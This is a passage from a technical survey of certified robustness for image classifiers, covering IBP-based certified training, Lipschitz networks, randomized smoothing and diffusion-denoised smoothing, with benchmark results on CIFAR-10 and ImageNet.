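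One problem is that the training loss can be discontinuous. Suppose that a neuron's input a lies between ℓ and u. For its output z, CROWN uses the lower bound z ≥ 0 if u is at most −ℓ, and z ≥ a otherwise. With ℓ = −1, a small training step that moves u from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the lower bound at a = −1 from 0 to −1. The loss can then jump, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect how the loss behaves after it. CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox have the same problem.

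The other property is sensitivity. Some bounds can respond very non-linearly to small changes in the weights, so the gradient is accurate only for very short steps. IBP is continuous and much less sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter methods, but improving one property often made another worse.

However, training with tighter bounds than IBP's sometimes certifies more pictures. In the CTBENCH comparison, a newer form of CROWN-IBP certified 22.14% of pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at 1/255, compared with 19.82% for IBP. It also did slightly better than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but at 8/255 IBP certified 35.28% and CROWN-IBP 32.59%.

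### Mixing bounds with attacks

Pure IBP training produces networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate. Adversarial training produces more accurate networks, but they are very hard to verify. Newer methods combine the two training methods.

- SABR runs an attack and computes IBP bounds only for a small box around the point it finds. In CTBENCH, the box had a tenth of the full radius for CIFAR-10 attacks of 2/255 and seven tenths for 8/255.
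- TAPS splits the network in two, using IBP bounds for the early layers and an attack on the later ones. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP minimises the weighted average (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP upper bound. The best α in CTBENCH was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

In the small network above, if the attack found the true worst case, the MTL-IBP loss would be 0.99 × 0.31 + 0.01 × 1.31, or about 0.32. This is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.31 than the IBP bound of 1.31 is.

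These mixed losses need not be upper bounds, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. A separate verifier produces the certificates after training. De Palma and colleagues tested several losses that can be adjusted smoothly from the attack loss to the IBP bound, and these performed about equally well once tuned. A closer estimate of the worst-case loss did not reliably give a better network. On their CIFAR-10 validation images, the best trade-offs came from losses that overestimated the worst case at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

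Networks trained with MTL-IBP need a much stronger verifier than networks trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that switching from IBP to an exact verifier raised the share of pictures certified from 54.22% to 55.99% for an IBP-trained network, and from 0.62% to 64.41% for an MTL-IBP network.

### Accuracy, computing time and architecture

The CTBENCH results show how much certified training reduces clean accuracy. In each pair below, the first figure is clean accuracy. The second is accuracy under attack for adversarial training and certified accuracy for the other two methods.

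| Test set and attack size | Natural training, clean | Adversarial training | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% / 72.41% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% / 35.93% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% / 33.16% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

MTL-IBP loses about 12 points of clean accuracy when trained against the smaller attacks and 37 points when trained against the larger one. Adversarial training loses much less, but the verifier could not certify those networks on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. On MNIST, where the task is easy, MTL-IBP loses almost no accuracy. At an attack size of 0.1, it reached 99.18% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for natural training.

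Weak proofs explain little of the shortfall in certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 kept 67.69% accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 percentage points to its certified accuracy. The rest of the shortfall comes from images that the network misclassifies, either under attack or without one.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for networks of this size. A training step takes about twice as long with IBP as an ordinary step, and about four times as long with CROWN-IBP. With SABR and MTL-IBP it takes about M + 2 times as long, where M is the number of attack steps, so a single-step attack makes it about three times as long. Mao and colleagues needed the following training times on one NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre processor.

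| Task | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8 hours | 28 hours |
| IBP training | 3 hours | 19 hours |
| MTL-IBP training | 10 hours | 42 hours |
| TAPS training | 31 hours | 78 hours |
| Verifying the MTL-IBP network | 75 hours | 1.4 hours |

For CIFAR-10, verifying the MTL-IBP network took over seven times as long as training it, or about 27 seconds per test image. A service would not have to run verification for each request, since the network still classifies an image in one forward pass. But without it, the service would have only the certified accuracy on the test set, and no proof of robustness for each new image.

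Tuning multiplies the compute required, because each setting needs a new training run and at least some verification, but it can raise certified accuracy. With corrected code and better settings, Mao and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%.

The larger restriction is on which networks can be trained at all. The CTBENCH figures above come from a seven-layer convolutional network with somewhat over 10 million weights. IBP's errors multiply with depth, so developers cannot simply switch to the deep networks that perform best under natural training. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the best network of De Palma and colleagues had 22.73% clean accuracy and 13.30% certified accuracy at 1/255. They contrast figures like these with a published result on full-size ImageNet, in which an adversarially trained network had 57.70%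 accuracy under attacks of 4/255. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) say in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that this gap has severely limited the use of certified defences.

### Training on noise

Training for randomized smoothing is simpler, because the classifier only has to recognise noisy pictures. The simplest method, Gaussian augmentation, adds fresh noise to every training picture, as Cohen and colleagues did. Each training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, and the method works with almost any architecture.

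SmoothAdv combines this with adversarial training. Its attack looks for a change that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, because the smoothed classifier must withstand the attack. With M attack steps and k noisy copies, a training step takes about k(M + 1) times as much computation as an ordinary one, or 88 times as much with ten steps and eight copies.

MACER does not run an attack during training. It replaces the hard vote in the radius formula with average class probabilities, which makes the radius differentiable, and adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger radius on correctly classified pictures. Training then takes roughly k times as much computation as ordinary training, where k is the number of noisy copies of each picture.

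All three methods still give up some accuracy to certify a larger radius, and developers normally train a separate network for each noise level. Even after this training, each certificate requires many noisy copies of the input.

Smoothing is also much weaker against L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues compare their networks with a recent smoothing method designed for these attacks. The smoothing method certified at most 51.98% of images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP certified 64.41% and 35.41%.

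### Lipschitz networks

Another option is to build the proof into the architecture. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. If a two-class network answers with the sign of its output f(x), no attacker can change the answer by moving the input less than |f(x)|/K in L2 distance. For example, an output of 0.8 and a constant of 1 give a certified radius of 0.8. The certificate is deterministic and takes a single forward pass.

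It is hard to guarantee a small K without making the network useless. K is at most the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024, which would reduce the radius in the example to less than 0.001. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each matrix and any stack of them has a constant of exactly 1.

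An ordinary gradient step would destroy this property. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply each matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The result is always orthogonal. Since A is small, they can usually approximate exp(A) by

I + A + A²/2,

with one or two further terms for larger steps, and they correct the accumulated error after every epoch. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

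The network also cannot use some standard components. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position in each direction, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and takes the absolute value of some of the results.

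Using a larger network to compensate for such restrictions is harder than in ordinary training, because every new layer also affects the Lipschitz constant. This is so even though certified models need the extra capacity more. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, and that tight Lipschitz certificates need still more.

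### One threat model, one attack size, one version

Developers have to decide what the certificate should cover before they start training. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for two L2 radii. At two billion weights, clean accuracy was 57.0% for the network trained for radius 0.14 and 41.0% for the one trained for radius 1.0. A certificate for a large radius also covers smaller ones, but training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy for everyone who uses the network.

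Switching between threat models is often impossible. IBP would have to enclose an L2 ball of radius 1 in a box that lets every pixel take any value, so its output bounds would be meaningless. An L2 certificate of radius r covers L-infinity changes of up to r/√n on an image with n values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, r = 1.0 covers changes of only about 0.66 of one pixel step.

Converting L2 certificates to L-infinity ones is more useful on small pictures. Hu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 512 million weights, partly on generated pictures. It had 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255. By the same formula, those certificates cover L-infinity changes of up to 1.95/255. The MTL-IBP network certifies more pictures, 64.41% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower. The comparison is not quite fair, since the MTL-IBP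 network is much smaller and had no generated training data. Still, it suggests that a good L2 network can sometimes compete on L-infinity changes without being trained for them.

An owner who wants to add new data or a new class also has to repeat the certified training and any separate verification. For the small MTL-IBP network, each update takes roughly 10 hours of training and 75 hours of verification, even if the settings need no further tuning.

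### Starting from weights that already work

An owner with a good model would prefer to start from its weights. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this works for IBP-based training. In the nearest case, Mao and colleagues begin their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet runs with one epoch of ordinary training, but that is far less than full training, and they start from weights scaled specially for IBP.

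Loose bounds may explain why it is hard to retrain an existing model with interval bound propagation (IBP). If the correct class leads by 5 and an attacker can lower that lead by at most 1, the worst-case loss is about 0.02. But IBP can overestimate the attacker's effect a thousandfold on networks trained without it. The guaranteed lead would then be 5 − 1,000 = −995, and the upper bound on the loss would be about 995. The quickest way to lower such a loss is to shrink weights and switch neurons off, which is likely to undo much of what the network has learned. Mao and colleagues also point out that neurons are hard to reactivate once switched off.

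Raising the attack size slowly makes the change less abrupt, but the network must still end up with very different weights. It is unknown how much of its original accuracy the network would keep.

An ordinary classifier is hard to convert into a Lipschitz network because it has the wrong kinds of layer and its matrices stretch some directions much more than others. Replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one would remove this uneven stretching but also change what the network computes. Unlike the other methods, noise-based training lets developers fine-tune an existing classifier on noisy or denoised pictures without changing its architecture.

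A trained network can also serve as a teacher. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trains a network adversarially and then trains a second one of the same design for certification. An extra loss term pulls the student's last hidden layer, and the IBP bounds on it, towards the teacher's values on the unattacked image. The base method is CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

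| Test set and attack size | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

The first CIFAR-10 teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy but 1.2% certified accuracy on 500 test images. The student reached 64.4% certified accuracy on the same images, so it can learn from a network that is almost impossible to certify. Naturally trained teachers gave worse results, which is discouraging for an owner who has only an ordinary model. The gains are also small compared with the accuracy lost through certified training, and the method requires training two networks.

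### How much results depend on the random seed

Gains of one or two points mean little if repeated training runs differ by more than that. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and data order. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. Using the α,β-CROWN verifier on 100 pictures per network, they certified an average of 54.3% of the pictures at an attack size of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks.

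Le and Cao argue that this casts doubt on improvements of up to 9.85 points that eleven papers reported without confidence intervals. But they trained their networks with the ordinary loss and no step to make them certifiable. The spread also depended on the attack size. It was largest where about half the pictures had certificates on average, and slight differences in robustness can then decide whether many pictures get one.

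Networks trained for certification vary far less. Over three seeds per method, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations in certified accuracy of at most 0.68 points. De Palma repeated the teacher comparison six times. The gains in clean accuracy were statistically clear in every setting, and so were the gains in certified accuracy, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Le and Cao's experiment is therefore weak evidence against certified training, though differences of a few tenths of a point still need repeated runs. The experiment is more relevant to anyone hoping to certify an ordinary model without retraining it, because two models with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how much one can prove about them.

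### Whether certified training scales

LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, has up to two billion weights, although people often say that certified training doesn't scale. Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with two earlier ones, LiResNet and BRONet, on full-size ImageNet. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Weights | L2 radius 0.14 | L2 radius 1.0 |
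|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated training pictures | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Training the largest version takes 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, or about 240 processor-hours per hundred epochs. Each epoch takes less than twice as long as one of BRONet's, although the network is 23 times as large. Size and computing time are therefore no longer fundamental barriers to certified training against L2 attacks.

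Making a network larger raises its certified accuracy, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added about one point at each radius. At radius 0.14, the two-billion-weight network is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated pictures, and Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide, with about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, larger networks overfit until the researchers added generated data.

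There has been no comparable advance for L-infinity attacks, where even the teacher method certifies only about 14% of reduced ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1/255. The old claim is therefore too broad, but certified training has not yet scaled in accuracy. Even at a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt has much lower clean and certified accuracy than the denoising pipeline of Carlini and colleagues has at 0.5, although that pipeline's guarantee is only probabilistic.

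## Putting a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

Randomized smoothing gives useful certificates only if the classifier can recognise pictures with added noise. Developers can train it on noisy pictures, or they can leave it unchanged and remove most of the noise first, as Salman and colleagues do in denoised smoothing. Later researchers have mostly looked for better denoisers or for ways to help the classifier handle denoising errors.

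### Why the proof still holds

Call the fixed classifier f and the denoiser D. Run one after the other, they form a single function f(D(x)) that takes a picture and returns a class, so the combination is itself a classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, and the defender can therefore smooth this one:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(D(x + noise)) = c) is largest.

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA) as before, but pA is now the share of noisy copies that get the winning class after denoising.

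The theorem holds however well or badly D works. A bad denoiser lowers pA, and therefore the radius, but it cannot make a certificate false. Earlier defences also cleaned up images before classifying them, but they tried to remove the attacker's changes, and stronger attacks later broke them. In denoised smoothing, D only has to remove noise that the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows exactly. The certificate holds even against an attacker who has D's weights.

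The defender must add noise to the picture before denoising it. If the denoiser ran first and the noise were added afterwards, the certificate would cover changes to the denoiser's output rather than to the picture, and a small change to the picture might alter that output a great deal.

### Training a denoiser for a particular classifier

Salman and colleagues tried two training objectives. The reconstruction objective makes D restore the original pixels, by minimising the average of

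‖D(x + noise) − x‖².

It needs only unlabelled pictures and does not involve the classifier. However, a picture can be close to the original in pixel values and still lack details that the classifier relies on. The stability objective therefore minimises the average of

cross-entropy(F(D(x + noise)), f(x)),

where F gives the classifier's probability for each class and f(x) is its answer on the clean picture. Training changes only D, but it needs gradients that pass back through the classifier. It needs no labels either, because the target is the classifier's own answer. Using the true labels instead gave similar results.

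Denoisers trained for stability led to more certificates than those trained for reconstruction, although their output images often looked worse. In one example, a stability-trained denoiser added strange artefacts to a noisy image of an elephant, while the reconstruction denoiser did not.

The owner of a classifier can compute the gradients for the stability objective, but a customer who uses it through an online service can't. For this case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on surrogates, which are other classifiers for the same task whose weights are available. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained from scratch for stability needed many surrogates (they used 14) to work well with an unseen ResNet-110. One surrogate was enough if they first trained the denoiser for reconstruction and then fine-tuned it for stability. On ImageNet, either a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 could serve as the surrogate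 for the defended ResNet-50, with about the same results.

The table shows certified accuracy for the unmodified classifier, the same classifier behind each kind of denoiser, and a network of the same design trained on noise.

| Test set and L2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on surrogates | Denoiser trained with gradients | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
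| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained with gradients comes within four points of noise training at radius 0.5. On ImageNet, it is 19 points behind at the same radius and 25 points behind at radius 1.0. This may be partly because Salman and colleagues lacked the resources to train ImageNet denoisers for stability from scratch, and only fine-tuned them for 20 epochs.

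The classifier stays fixed, but the defence still requires training a denoiser. Training a small CIFAR-10 denoiser took under an hour on one processor for reconstruction and about ten hours for stability. On ImageNet, training for reconstruction took nine hours on four processors, and the fine-tuning took another 36 to 42 hours. All these times are for a single noise level.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing

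The ready-made image generator that Carlini and colleagues used as a denoiser is a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. In training, it sees pictures of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1. The number α depends on the timestep t. It is close to 1 at the first timestep, where the picture is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last.

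Randomized smoothing instead uses x + σ · noise, without shrinking the picture. Multiplying this by √α gives √α · x + σ√α · noise, which has the right form if σ√α = √(1 − α), or

σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The pipeline then works as follows.

1. Choose σ, compute α = 1/(1 + σ²) and look up the timestep with that α.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to the picture.
3. Multiply the result by √α.
4. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep and take its estimate of the clean picture.
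5. Give this estimate to the classifier and record the answer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and compute the radius from the winning class's share of the votes.

Suppose σ = 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The diffusion models in these experiments use values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so the noise has strength 1.0 on their scale. This gives α = 0.5, and the pipeline multiplies each noisy copy by about 0.71. A radius computed on the wider scale has to be halved to convert it back to the 0-to-1 scale.

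Carlini and colleagues tested whether a denoiser built for a single noise level does better at that level than a general one. They trained CIFAR-10 diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how often a fixed classifier correctly labelled the denoised images.

| Noise used to train the denoiser | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
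| The three levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of an ordinary diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The denoisers trained for a single noise level did worst, even at that level. They were nearly useless at other levels; with the one trained at σ = 0.25, accuracy was only 16.2% at σ = 0.5. Training on many levels probably explains part of the improvement over the custom denoisers of 2020, and it lets the defender choose any σ without training another denoiser.

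### One denoising step or many

Diffusion models normally generate pictures in hundreds of steps, but Carlini and colleagues denoise in only one. That step estimates the average of all clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. The result is blurry but mostly faithful to the original.

Each step of the full process mixes such an estimate with the current noisy picture and adds a little fresh noise. The final picture is sharper and more realistic, but many of its details were not in the original. If the noise has left only a vague animal shape, the process may turn it into a detailed animal of the wrong species, which the classifier labels with high confidence. The fresh noise also destroys some of the remaining information about the original. In the experiments, classifiers classified one-step pictures correctly more often than pictures from the full process.

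The problem seems to be the added randomness, because a multi-step method without fresh noise did better than a single step. This method used 18 steps and 35 runs of the diffusion model per picture. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, from 35.8% to 53.8%. A vision transformer (ViT) that was less affected by blur improved only from 50.8% to 54.0%. A certificate needs thousands of noisy copies, so 35 diffusion runs for each copy would take a lot of computation, and the one-step version has remained the usual choice.

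### Results beside noise-trained rivals

On ImageNet, the fixed pipeline had much higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at small radii, but much lower accuracy at the largest radius. The right-hand column gives the best noise-trained method that Carlini and colleagues list for each radius.

| L2 radius | Fixed classifier with diffusion denoiser | Best noise-trained rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
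| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as ahead up to radius 2, but by their own figures it falls slightly behind at 1.5.

Certifying a radius of 3.0 requires noise of σ = 1.0, which lowers the pipeline's clean accuracy to 60.0%, from 82.8% at σ = 0.25. It also requires 99.87% of the votes to go to one class. With the 10,000 noisy copies used in this test, at most three votes can go to other classes, while 100,000 copies would allow about 100. A larger sample might therefore have raised the 13.1% certified accuracy somewhat.

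### Whether the robustness is free

Carlini and colleagues' title describes the robustness as "for free", but their classifiers were trained on extra data, so the comparison above doesn't separate the effect of the denoiser from that of a better classifier. They examined this on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet and a diffusion model, both trained only on CIFAR-10. The ViT was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. Clean accuracy is for the noise level used at radius 0.5.

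| Classifier behind the diffusion denoiser | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, fixed | No | 83.8% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ViT, fixed | Yes | 88.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 85.9% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 91.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Without extra data or fine-tuning, the pipeline reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best noise-trained method without extra data. Switching to the ViT added 7.3 points, but the ViT is also larger and has a different design, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images added 8.1 points without extra data. Researchers with only CIFAR-10 could therefore beat noise training at this radius, but only by changing the classifier's weights.

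Two ImageNet studies compare denoising with retraining on classifiers of similar size. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested a ResNet-50 with each method. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, list results for a noise-trained large vision transformer (ViT-L), which is about the same size as the fixed classifier of Carlini and colleagues.

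| Classifier and L2 radius | Fixed, with diffusion denoiser | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.5 | 49.2% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50, 1.0 | 33.2% | 37.0% |
| ViT-L, 0.5 | 71.1% | 70.2% |
| ViT-L, 1.0 | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-L, 2.0 | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| ViT-L, 3.0 | 13.1% | 17.0% |

At radius 0.5, denoising and noise training are less than a point apart for both classifiers. At larger radii, noise training eventually does better. Most of denoising's 14-point lead over earlier methods at radius 0.5 therefore seems to come from using a larger classifier with better pretraining, which helps noise training almost as much.

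The result is still good for owners of finished models. In 2020, leaving a ResNet-50 unchanged instead of retraining it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 19 points. With a diffusion denoiser, the loss is approximately zero. The owner doesn't have to train anything, provided that someone has already trained a good diffusion model on similar pictures. Each prediction does take extra computation, since the large denoiser has to run once for every noisy copy.

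### Where the denoiser goes wrong

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give a simple formula for the denoiser's error. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it. If the true noise is ε and the estimate is ε̂, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

If the denoiser estimates the noise perfectly, its output is the original picture. Otherwise, the output is the original plus the estimation error multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure of how different two pictures look to people.

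The denoiser's output differs from the pictures the classifier was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Some of the difference is blur and unusual texture, which a classifier could learn to ignore. But if the denoiser has replaced the object with something from another class, the picture may contain little evidence of the right answer. Fine-tuning the classifier should therefore help much more with unfamiliar texture than with lost content.

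The noise level at which content is lost depends on the images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with noise of σ = 1.0. A small fixed classifier behind a diffusion denoiser certified 80.4% of digits at radius 2.25, while the best noise-trained version of that classifier certified 33.5%. Digits have so little detail that the denoiser can often restore them even from heavy noise. Poor results at large radii are therefore typical for photographs but not inherent in the method.

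### Adapting the classifier to denoised pictures

The simplest remedy for covariate shift is the fine-tuning that Carlini and colleagues tried. They add random noise to training pictures, denoise them and train the classifier on the results. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that this gives the classifier too few of the worst cases, and they search for those deliberately:

1. Draw random noise ε for a training picture.
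2. Add it, denoise the picture once and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Change ε slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Denoise the picture again with the new noise and train the classifier on the result.

One such change per picture was enough in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. The search needs gradients through both the classifier and the diffusion model, but training updates only the classifier's weights. The certification procedure stays the same.

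On ImageNet, they used a classifier with 87 million weights.

| L2 radius | Fixed | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Each result comes from only 100 pictures, so the 95% margin of error is about nine points for a result of 74%. The improvement over the fixed classifier is fairly convincing, but the six-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 0.5 is a difference of only six pictures. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 pictures and gave similar results at radius 0.5, with 45.2% for the fixed classifier, 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.8% after worst-case fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.2% compared with 78.4% for the fixed classifier.

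At radius 3.0, fine-tuning on worst-case noise more than doubled certified accuracy on ImageNet. If that result holds on more images, much of the weakness at high noise comes from the classifier's unfamiliarity with denoised images, and less from lost content.

### Adapters that replace the denoiser

Deng and colleagues use no denoiser. They split the classifier into a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer that turns those numbers into a class. The extractor's original weights stay fixed, and a small added network called a certifying adapter corrects its output:

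class = last layer(extractor(noisy picture) + adapter(noisy picture)).

One method trains an adapter and the classifier's last layer on noisy images. For vision transformers, the adapter is a set of thin LoRA matrices that adds roughly 0.3 million weights to a ViT-L. Like other adapters, it is not a wrapper in the strict sense. To recover the original classifier, the owner has to remove the adapter and restore the old last layer.

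On ImageNet, the adapted ViT-L certified 75.4% of images at radius 0.5, 65.1% at 1.0 and 23.9% at 3.0. All three figures are higher than those for the fixed classifier with a diffusion denoiser, and the adapted model does not need to run a large diffusion model on each noisy copy. An owner with full access to the model may therefore do better with a small amount of training than with a large denoiser.

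An adapter trained for one noise level can fail at another. On ImageNet, an adapter trained at σ = 0.25 gave 75.8% accuracy at that level and 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters on one extractor, with some joint fine-tuning afterwards, gave 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each result was within five percentage points of that from the adapter trained only for that noise level.

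The CIFAR-10 results should not count as evidence for adapters until someone else reproduces them. Deng and colleagues report 92.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, while the other methods they list for the same kind of transformer reach between 32% and 38%. They may have measured the radius on enlarged images, which might explain the gap. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies every L2 distance by about seven, so a radius of 1.0 would correspond to about 0.14 on the original. This is a guess, and it would not explain their unusually high results for convolutional networks.

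### Denoisers for pictures without training data

Diffusion models trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 are easy to find, but someone whose classifier works on other kinds of images may have neither a suitable diffusion model nor the classifier's training data. Choi and colleagues therefore use a general text-to-image model, and their method needs only the names of the classes.

Many popular text-to-image models cannot serve as the denoiser because they remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, whereas smoothing adds noise to the pixels. Choi and colleagues use the part of a pixel-based model that turns small pictures into large ones. This part normally receives a noisy large picture and an enlarged small one. They use the same noisy picture for both inputs and set the noise level of the second 1.8 times too high, which makes the model rely less on the fine detail in that input. With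 this correction, certified accuracy for one ImageNet classifier rose from 25.2% to 29.6% at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25.

With every weight fixed, a ResNet-50 with the general denoiser in front of it certified 47.0% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 and 27.4% at radius 1.0. The diffusion model trained on ImageNet reached 49.2% and 33.2%, so the general denoiser is almost as good for small attacks. Fine-tuning both the denoiser and the classifier on a few pictures per task, generated from the class names, raised the results to 50.4% and 34.0%. The owner supplies no pictures at any stage, although the text-to-image model learned from a very large collection.

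The method works much less well on unusual pictures. Choi and colleagues tested it with CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. On eight fairly ordinary test sets, CLIP's average clean accuracy was 70.3%, and the adapted pipeline certified 44.5% at radius 0.5. On three specialised sets, it certified far fewer:

| Pictures | CLIP's clean accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 |
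|---|---|---|
| Diseased crops | 20.9% | 4.3% |
| Satellite photographs | 42.6% | 11.0% |
| Skin lesions | 27.3% | 5.8% |

CLIP's poor clean accuracy on the specialised datasets probably only partly explains its low certified accuracy there. Certified accuracy was 63% of clean accuracy on the ordinary datasets but only 21% to 26% of it on the specialised ones. A hospital or a mapping company would probably need a denoiser trained on its own kind of image.

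### Combining the denoiser and the classifier

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, keep the idea of diffusion but build a new model that recognises noisy pictures in a single pass. During pretraining, they add the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring strengths. They train the network to give these two versions similar internal representations, and to give versions of different pictures dissimilar ones. Because each strength is linked to the next, heavily noised pictures end up with representations close to those of clean ones. The researchers then fine-tune the network on labelled noisy pictures.

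On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, with about 85 times less computation at inference. This suggests that the large separate denoiser mainly serves to avoid training, and that a developer willing to train can do without it. But the method replaces the owner's existing model instead of protecting it.

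### A different noise level for each picture

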